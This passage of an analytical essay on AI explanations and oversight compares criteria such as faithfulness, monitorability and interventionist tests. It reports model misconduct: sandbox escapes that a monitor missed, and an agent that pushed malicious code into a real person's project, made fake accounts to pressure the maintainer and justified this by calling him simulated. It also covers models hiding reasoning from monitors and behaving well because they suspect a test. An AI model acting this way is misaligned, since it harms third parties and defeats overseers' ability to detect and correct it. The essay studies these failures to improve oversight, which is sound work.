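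The connection doesn't mean that the explanation describes the computation. The model's claim that its answer would change to B could be true whatever mechanism led to the answer. The model may also be simulating itself, in which case the shared activations would be those it needs to answer the question again. The evidence was less clear when Guo and colleagues compared the explanation with the model's answer without the cue, because patches had related effects on both in only one direction.

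So far, no single model has shown both broad transfer and a connection to its own state. Each of Guo and colleagues' models learned about only one kind of cue, while CHIVE's models learned about many kinds of influence but showed no privileged access. Karvonen's team added a similar penalty to CHIVE's training for Qwen3-8B. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions.

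The penalty may still be useful because it could let developers add explanation training at the end of a model's development without altering its other behaviour. Leaving the chain of thought alone is also an advantage, because pressure on a model's reasoning text can teach it to hide its reasoning.

CHIVE's training may also have changed too little of the model for coupling to appear. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank, which Karvonen and colleagues set to 64. When Guo and colleagues tried LoRA on multiple-choice hints, they found no coupling at ranks up to 80, but it appeared at 96 and grew stronger up to 256. Repeating CHIVE's training at a higher rank, or with all of the model's weights, would show whether this explains the difference.

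## Which oversight decisions each criterion can support

An explanation that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. A monitor may have only seconds to stop a model's harmful action, and stopping it doesn't require knowing why the model attempted it. Someone whose loan application was rejected may have weeks to dispute the decision, but she needs to know the reason for it. The table compares five decisions that people use explanations to make.

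| Decision | What must be true of the explanation | Criterion that best secures it | Main error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping misconduct as it happens | It contains signs of misconduct that the monitor can recognise | None fully; simulatability comes closest, with the monitor as the reader | Misconduct that leaves no readable sign |
| Releasing a model | It gives the real reason for good behaviour in tests | Interventionist where the reason is in the situation, mechanistic where it is only in the activations | Unspoken suspicion of being tested |
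| Finding the cause of an incident | It names something whose absence would have prevented the incident | Interventionist | Differences between the replay and the original |
| Choosing a repair | It names something the developer can change | Interventionist for changes to prompts, mechanistic for changes inside the model | Side effects that nobody tested for |
| Giving a person reasons to contest | It names everything that decided this one case | Interventionist, applied to the single case | Omitted factors and chance |

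### Flagging misconduct while a model works

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser. A live monitor is usually a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. The monitor has to tell misconduct from ordinary work, so monitorability matters most, which is how well a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from what the agent writes and does.

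Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that live monitoring needs monitorability rather than faithfulness, according to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026; not the Li who trained models to describe their features). Emmons's team distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. When a task is hard enough, the model has to write down its steps, which a monitor can read.

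In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that reasoning text can be a valuable safety layer even if it is incomplete. Misbehaving models have often written things like "Let's hack". A monitor that reads this can block the next action even if the text omits many of the action's causes. Korbak and colleagues regard tests of faithfulness as only a proxy for what a monitor needs. Most of these tests use simple questions, and they don't distinguish cases where a model must write down its reasoning from cases where it merely tends to.

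Researchers have therefore begun to test monitors directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test, in which a monitor must detect that a change to the input influenced the model, find the steps of a valid solution in the reasoning, or detect a property of the output such as cheating on a coding task. Only the first resembles the usual test of faithfulness. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between a model's control over its written reasoning and its monitorability depended on the kind of test used.

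Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real. This may still be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, which Korbak and colleagues give as an example of a response with little downside. But such an alarm would be a poor basis for shutting down a customer's account.

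#### The case against relying on monitoring alone

Korbak and colleagues don't recommend relying on monitoring alone. If a model can do something harmful without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the model is safe. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and future models may learn to disguise the reasoning they write. Training can also make the text less revealing, for instance by rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning.

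Some of these concerns have become more pressing since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

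*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. This weakens the argument that a model has to write down its plans, although a long cyberattack may still need more steps than a model can manage internally. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

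Monitoring only a model's actions isn't a sufficient substitute for reading its reasoning. The institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, in simulated sandboxes, which are enclosures meant to limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that the model carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

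False reasons can also mislead a monitor that does read the reasoning. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project after claiming that the person was a simulated part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) warns that a monitor may accept such a justification. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

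A live monitor therefore needs protection from false explanations, even though it doesn't need faithful ones. When an agent justifies a risky action by claiming that its target is simulated, the monitor should check the evidence for the claim. Mythos 5 argued that the project's owner was simulated partly because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers keep such a file, so it was no evidence of a simulation.

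### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Li and colleagues divide claims about written reasoning into four properties:

- *Reasoning visibility* means that an observer has access to some reasoning text.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the mechanistic criterion applied to that text.
- *Mechanistic localizability* means that researchers can find a compact part of the network whose alteration changes the behaviour predictably.
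- *Behavioural monitorability* means that a specified monitor detects the behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

The researchers ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations that predicted whether its text identified a flaw. When they removed the variation along this direction, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for random directions. This is some evidence that the model used what the direction represents, but it isn't strong, because the $p$-value was 0.051 and the researchers could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases.

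They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked it to classify each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's accuracy was 0.42, while always answering "correct" would have scored 0.53. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a program to write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this, but the functions involved all stop at the first null character, so the text would have fitted. Even if the reasoning was an honest record of the model's mistake, the jury did not notice the mistake.

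The comparison of 0.42 with 0.53 makes the jury look worse than it probably is. Li and colleagues deliberately included disproportionately many cases that monitors get wrong, so the score doesn't estimate performance on ordinary code. When the only question was whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against the same baseline, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A jury with models from three companies scored 0.71, which was significant in an exploratory test. The study is better evidence that monitoring failures can come from the monitors themselves than that models can't judge security reasoning.

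#### A monitor that succeeds without explaining anything

In the second case study, a planted-cue experiment, a Stanford professor's supposed opinion changed the DeepSeek model's answer from right to wrong. A monitor separated 11 such cases from 11 controls without error. But the monitor had the answer key and every control answer was correct, so checking the answers against the key would have given the same score. The result doesn't show that the model's reasoning helped the monitor.

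Li and colleagues next looked for a compact mechanism behind the professor's influence. They patched activations from a run without the professor's opinion into a run with it. Let $m$ be the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the professor's. As in Guo and colleagues' patching experiment, the effect of a patch, $R$, is the share of the difference in $m$ between the two runs that the patch restores. Li and colleagues limited $R$ to between 0 and 1 and compared its average in cases where the professor had changed the answer with its average in controls. None of seven analyses found a site where patching reliably had a larger effect in the changed cases. One scan seemed to find such a site, but the result disappeared in follow-up tests.

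This doesn't show that no compact mechanism exists. $R$ is a poor basis for comparing the two groups, because the difference between the two runs can be tiny when the professor had little effect. Suppose $m$ falls from 2.0 to 1.9 in a control, and a patch restores it to 2.0. $R$ is then 1, even though the patch moved the score by only 0.1. If $m$ falls from 2 to −2 in a changed case and a patch brings it back to 0, the patch has moved the score by 2, but $R$ is only 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this problem and the limits on $R$ make their negative results hard to interpret.

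#### Stating which links are tested

Li and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight come with a "licensing statement" that lists the property claimed, the kind of text or internal data examined, and each link in the argument from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict. Each link is supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. A conclusion is "licensed" if all the links it needs are supported, "conditionally licensed" if some are assumed and none is unsupported, and "not licensed" if any is unsupported.

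Their example is a university that wants to use the DeepSeek model as a tutor and worries that it will defer to false claims of authority:

| Intended use | Link it depends on | Status of the link | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers that authority swayed, in cases like those tested | From the reasoning and answer to the monitor | Supported | Licensed |
| Treating answers as based on the stated reasoning | From the reasoning to the answer | Assumed | Conditionally licensed |
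| Showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model got its answer | From the computation to the reasoning | Unsupported | Not licensed |

The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of a selected set of cases, but this didn't show that it correctly described the professor's influence. The university could therefore use the monitor, but it couldn't tell students that the reasoning is the model's real reasoning. Even this use is very narrow, because the monitor relied on an answer key that a tutor won't have for most questions students bring.

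The proposal is sensible, mainly because it would stop a developer from testing a monitor and then advertising the model as transparent. But its categories need adjusting, because Li and colleagues count a link as unsupported even if the test was inconclusive. A developer who ran a small, inconclusive test would then lose a conditional licence that a developer who ran no test could keep. The proposal would be better if it separated evidence against a link from a lack of evidence, and required a test of any assumption on which a high-stakes decision depends.

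### Judging a model before release

A developer about to release a model wants to know how it will behave in situations that the tests didn't include. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. A result like this is reassuring only if whatever made the models behave well persists after release.

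After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's reasoning for stopping was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If these reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are gone. An evaluator can test this by removing them, for instance by giving the model a working email account, and rerunning the challenge. The interventionist criterion suits this kind of reason well because the obstacle is part of the situation and the evaluator controls it.

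Hidden aims are harder to test for. If a model intends to misbehave only when nobody is watching, its explanations may still predict its behaviour in every test. To detect the aim, the evaluator needs either a case in which the aim would change the model's behaviour or evidence from inside the model.

#### Suspicion of being tested

The hardest case is a model that behaves well because it suspects a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question may have prompted the idea, but the model may also have suspected a test during the runs without writing it down.

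Anthropic's later models attacked much less often but suspected they were being tested much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

A simple calculation shows how much suspicion can hide. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, and $r$ the rate of misconduct in the remaining runs. If nothing is known about what the model would have done in the suspicious runs without its suspicion, then its rate of misconduct $p$ in the same situations, if it never suspected a test, lies between these limits:

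$$(1-s)\,r \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-s)\,r + s$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves during testing. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, $p$ is at most 2%. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, $p$ could be anywhere from 0% to 96%. It is unlikely to be as high as 96%, but the test results alone can't rule that out. The 96% figure comes from UK AISI, which found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in that share of cases. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator can recognise every run in which the model suspects a test, which isn't possible when the model doesn't state its suspicion.

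To narrow the range, the evaluator would have to remove the model's suspicion and leave everything else the same. Telling the model that the situation is real may not convince it, and might make it more suspicious. A more realistic test changes the files, the people and the tools along with the suspicion. Comparing runs where the model was suspicious with runs where it wasn't doesn't solve the problem either, because a cautious model may be more likely both to notice a test and to behave well.

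The mechanistic criterion is most needed when a model may suspect a test without saying so, since an unspoken suspicion exists only in the activations. Researchers could look for an internal representation of "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model misbehaves. But this might also suppress caution, which could itself cause misbehaviour. As a control, they could make the same change in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If its behaviour gets worse there too, the change has probably affected more than suspicion.

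Finding a representation of suspicion isn't enough, because the model may not act on it. Karvonen and colleagues failed to predict the effects of prompt edits with activation-reading tools, and Li and colleagues looked for the professor's influence without finding it. Both results are reasons for caution. An evaluator who can't establish why a model behaved well should treat its good behaviour as weaker evidence and rely more on safeguards that work whatever the model's reasons are.

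#### What developers publish

In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document about the model's testing, Anthropic admitted that it had no viable test of reasoning faithfulness. That same year, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, along with their methods and limitations.

More recent disclosures focus on what models do and say in realistic conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card included a section on forecasting misconduct by simulating internal use of its coding agent, Codex. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported that 0.76% of internal deployment traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. In those cases the model was doing real work, so a model's remark that nothing is real is not good evidence that it is in a test, and an evaluator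 shouldn't dismiss misconduct because of such a remark.

Anthropic has also published investigations of its models' misconduct. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access.

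These measurements are more useful for release decisions than admitting that no test exists. But they are evidence about monitorability and behaviour, and a developer could produce all of them without establishing that any of the model's stated reasons was true.

### Finding the cause of an incident

After an incident, investigators can rerun the event with a fact changed, which a live monitor can't do. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the test also gave it access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

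The model had called the people it targeted "personas". An obvious explanation for the attack is that the model thought they were simulated. If so, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this.

1. They cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had it summarise its work so far. Agents routinely do this on long tasks, when their history no longer fits in the space available.
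2. They replaced misleading words in the summary with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real maintainer.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

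They ran the third step 25 times for each of nine versions of the summary, which had between 0 and 16 additions. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. An overseer who trusted the model's answer would have expected it to stop.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 additions, and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three runs, which are alarming, but the comparison also provides the study's clearest causal result. The explicit prohibition prevented most of the attacks, although evidence that the victim was real had made no measurable difference.

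The model's false claim may still have played a part. The researchers changed the evidence in front of the model, but not necessarily what it treated as true while it worked. They interrupted the runs with all 16 additions to ask about the maintainer, and the later in the task they asked, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. The model may have reasoned its way back to the convenient conclusion and then acted on it.

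Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, which they call "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this.

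The replay therefore supports the modest conclusion that a lack of information didn't cause the attack. It doesn't show what happened inside the model. Its results come from a simulation, and some depend on how a question was worded. Five other models often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

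### Choosing a repair

An explanation that identifies a cause may suggest a repair, but only if the developer can change that cause. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, a model invented a file name when it needed to use a tool and the user hadn't supplied a file. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, included a rule to respond with "NO other text". When the investigator removed this rule, the model responded that the file was missing. The developer can rewrite the rule without knowing how the model processed it.

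Another model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting a program into MATLAB, a language for technical computing. It did the same with other MATLAB requests but never with two other languages. The model seems to have acquired this habit in training, so the prompt may not contain a line to delete. The developer could add an instruction to keep the user's data, or train the model on better examples. Removing the habit by editing the network requires a mechanistic explanation and a mechanism compact enough to edit. Such an edit can have side effects. In Li and colleagues' security study, even edits along random directions changed between 5 and 11 of the model's verdicts.

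Repairs depend less on true explanations than the other decisions do, because a developer can test a repair directly. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section prevented most attacks, whatever caused the model's behaviour. A false explanation may even lead to a repair that works. But the developer still can't be sure how the repaired model will behave in cases the tests didn't cover. A ban on attacking one maintainer, for instance, might not protect the next one. This is why Järviniemi and colleagues also call for better sandboxes and monitoring, which can limit the damage even when nobody has identified the cause.

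### Giving an affected person reasons to contest

Someone contesting a decision, such as a bank's rejection of her loan application, needs the reasons for her own case. An average score like NSG can't guarantee that the explanation she receives gives them. The interventionist criterion is more useful because the bank can rerun her application with the stated factor changed.

Suppose the model's explanation for rejecting her is that she earns $18,000 and the minimum is $20,000. She could reply that her income is $22,000, that the bank approved others who earned less, or that the minimum is unfair to part-time workers. The explanation has to be specific enough to allow these objections. "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" may be true, but it gives her nothing to dispute.

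When a rejection has two causes that are each sufficient, such as a low income and a missed payment, the explanation also has to include both. The bank should therefore check that the application succeeds once all the stated problems are corrected. If it still fails, the explanation has left out a cause.

Chance can also affect the decision. If the model rejects the same application in 12 of 20 runs, the applicant's income can't fully explain her rejection. The bank could tell her this, but it would do better to stop using a model whose decisions on the same facts vary so much.

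Rerunning the model with one factor changed isn't enough to resolve some complaints. An applicant may suspect that the model used her postcode as a substitute for her ethnicity. Changing her stated ethnicity would have no effect if the model never received it. Changing her postcode could show that it mattered, but not whether the model used it as a sign of ethnicity or of something else, such as local house prices. Evidence from inside the model could help to distinguish these possibilities, although she might reasonably object to the postcode's effect on people like her whichever was true.

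Giving her the model's raw reasoning wouldn't solve these problems, because it may be long and may omit the factor that mattered. Korbak and colleagues also warn that showing reasoning to users could pressure developers to train it to look safe, which might make it less useful to monitors. The bank can avoid this by giving her a separate explanation, written after the decision and tested by rerunning her application. She usually can't run those tests herself, so she has to rely on the bank or an independent reviewer to run them honestly.
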